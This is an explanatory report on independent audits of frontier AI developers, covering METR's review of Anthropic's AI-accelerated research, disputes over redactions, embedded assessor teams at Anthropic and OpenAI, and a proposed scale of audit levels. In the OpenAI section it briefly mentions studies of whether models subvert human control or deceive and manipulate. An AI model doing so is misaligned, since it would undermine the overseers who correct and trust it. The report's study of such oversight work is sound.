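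A company could also leave, without any announcement, at any time before it approved the release of its information. Suppose METR had started with six companies and found serious problems at two of them, which then left. The public would have read only about the other four and might have taken them to represent the industry. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened because, as in Dye's theory of silence, a company that left would look the same as one that never joined. The four named companies did accept a fairly unflattering conclusion, so they weren't staying only for praise.

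The silent exit probably influenced the work even if no company used it, because METR knew it could lose a participant's data by pressing too hard for disclosure. METR said that its dependence on good working relationships with companies had affected both the exit option and its relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

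Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, but avoiding comparisons is a greater loss to the public, because a customer or regulator would like to know which of the four companies is the least careful. The redactions also removed some interesting details that supported METR's main points. METR didn't note these removals in the text because it didn't think readers needed the details to judge its conclusions. It stood by those conclusions but said future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

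### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

In May 2026, METR reviewed the published reasoning about AI-accelerated research in Anthropic's February risk report and decided that it did not adequately support the conclusion. METR criticised the size, questions and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

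The February section had no redactions for METR to judge. But according to METR's updated review, the section relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, which Anthropic summarised without publishing. METR did not assess whether leaving this material out was appropriate. A company can withhold as much by summarising its evidence as by redacting it, and readers are less likely to ask what a summary leaves out.

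METR then carried out a much deeper assessment, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures for the computing used in different stages of training, records of past efficiency gains, staff surveys and counts of the code staff produced. METR interviewed about 15 key employees and met frequently with two of the company's leading researchers on the subject. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to supply relevant information that it considered too sensitive, according to the extracts in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

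METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Over a year, those two figures would mean about 16 months' or three years' worth of progress at the old pace. Most of the staff on the project accepted the central estimate, despite some disagreements. They attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI, also with considerable uncertainty.

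A narrower estimate came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 this score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It warned that the index favours tasks with checkable answers, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, so the estimate could also be too low.

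According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR found such reports hard to interpret. If they were accurate, most of the extra productivity had not yet turned into faster progress.

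The estimate also depended on models that the public could not use. Zvi notes that Anthropic had earlier put the increase at about 1.7 times, and that the newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. He argues that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal results made that interpretation much harder to defend. They included results from Model 2, which Anthropic had described in August, and from two later models, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Model 4 finished training in September or October, weeks before METR published its findings.

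METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had been too reassuring. In that report, Anthropic was already less confident in its claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement, Benzinga reported. After comparing the public report with a private version and other internal data, METR judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Redactions limited how precisely METR could give its own estimates, so readers could not learn exactly how large the understatement was.

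### The argument over the redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR could still publish its conclusions, say whether they depended on the removed material, and list in a table the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they protected.

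Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially harmful and might hand others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the costs and benefits.

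METR said that the report did not achieve transparency about evidence, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for such an important question. Much of the hidden evidence could support several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, so another expert might reach a different answer from the same data. METR's view of the possible bottlenecks had also changed several times as it received more detail, so the information Anthropic refused to supply might have changed that view again.

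McCandlish's argument is strong for a training method that rivals could copy, but weaker for facts that show only how fast Anthropic is moving, especially since the company let METR publish the headline figure. Readers can't tell how much of the redacted material is of each kind. They also can't assume that Anthropic hid mainly bad news, because the company was preparing to sell shares and evidence of very fast research might have pleased investors.

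The conclusions were still useful. METR's Ajeya Cotra said that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Outsiders could ask Anthropic about that claim without seeing the evidence. Days later, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, though it based this on forecasts. Zvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and said Congress should ask for the full version. If Congress kept the report confidential, a second group could check METR's reasoning without publishing a guide for rivals.

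### Embedded assessors at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, while the acceleration assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced a separate and more permanent arrangement. Six METR employees received desks, company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment.

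The six normally can't see customer data, legally privileged conversations or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worried that the architecture could leak, because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It would still try to share architectural details when a question seriously required them. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's material.

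Anthropic can't veto the team's publications and can demand redactions only within narrow categories set in advance. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. METR had no such protection in the November assessment, where Anthropic could remove any non-public fact. The new terms correct one of the main weaknesses of the old ones, though how well will depend on how broadly Anthropic reads the categories.

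UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system in which METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access than METR and can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, see the least, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

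Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic chose METR and invited it in, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away and the government behind them can punish it.

Gyges (2026) made a similar objection a month earlier in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that financial auditors with such ties would generally have to step aside.

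METR depends on AI companies more for access than for money. It takes no funding from them and can't accept donations from the employees of frontier developers, although it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies provide. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. It could survive losing any one company's goodwill, but it could not do this kind of work without access.

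METR's record contains evidence both for and against its independence. It published criticism of Anthropic's February and August risk reports, which an evaluator beholden to Anthropic would probably have avoided. But it has also admitted that its relationships affect which redactions it contests. The published criticism shows that Anthropic tolerates a good deal of it, but readers can't tell from it what METR decided not to say.

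### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own version, with four organisations, a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing or internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to judge whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

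According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will run two assessments that focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse training runs as they happen. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish its findings.

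These mandates are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. In September, Sam Altman had promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that access limited to each project's needs does not fulfil that promise. Limiting access is partly justified, since a person who studies one training run doesn't need to see everything. But an assessor who can examine only what the agreement covers may miss a problem that nobody thought to include.

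Apollo will publish two reports, which will identify the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions.

Apollo also can't publish information based on what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its findings. The rule protects OpenAI from having a misinformed employee's guess published, but it also makes casual conversation less useful for exposing something managers want to hide. If an engineer told Apollo about a failed safeguard that left no record Apollo could see, and OpenAI declined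 to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not what the engineer said. In a small team, asking OpenAI for confirmation might also reveal who had talked.

### A proposal for standard audits

Each of these arrangements has its own terms, so it is hard to know how much reassurance a given review should provide. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a common scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define an audit as an independent party's rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. They accept that much of this information must stay confidential, so they don't expect publication alone to solve the problem.

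One scale for these audits has four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods meant to work even if it tries to deceive them. A reader who knew an audit's level would have some idea of what it could have detected, even without seeing the evidence.

By this standard, METR's October 2025 review would rank near the bottom, since it relied mainly on documents and answers that Anthropic supplied. The embedded team at Anthropic should be able to go further, because it can use internal tools and talk to many employees. But it works within limits that Anthropic set, and the company could still hide a project from it.

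If customers and insurers came to expect a certain level of audit, a developer that accepted only a weaker one would have to explain why. The scale would not help much if developers could choose a lenient auditor or abandon an audit halfway without telling anyone, so standard terms would have to cover withdrawal as well as access.

The higher levels bring back the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. To detect deliberate deception, an auditor has to see more of the company's original records, which makes the auditor a more valuable target for rivals and spies. A developer may be willing to give an auditor this much access to its incident records long before it does so for its training methods.
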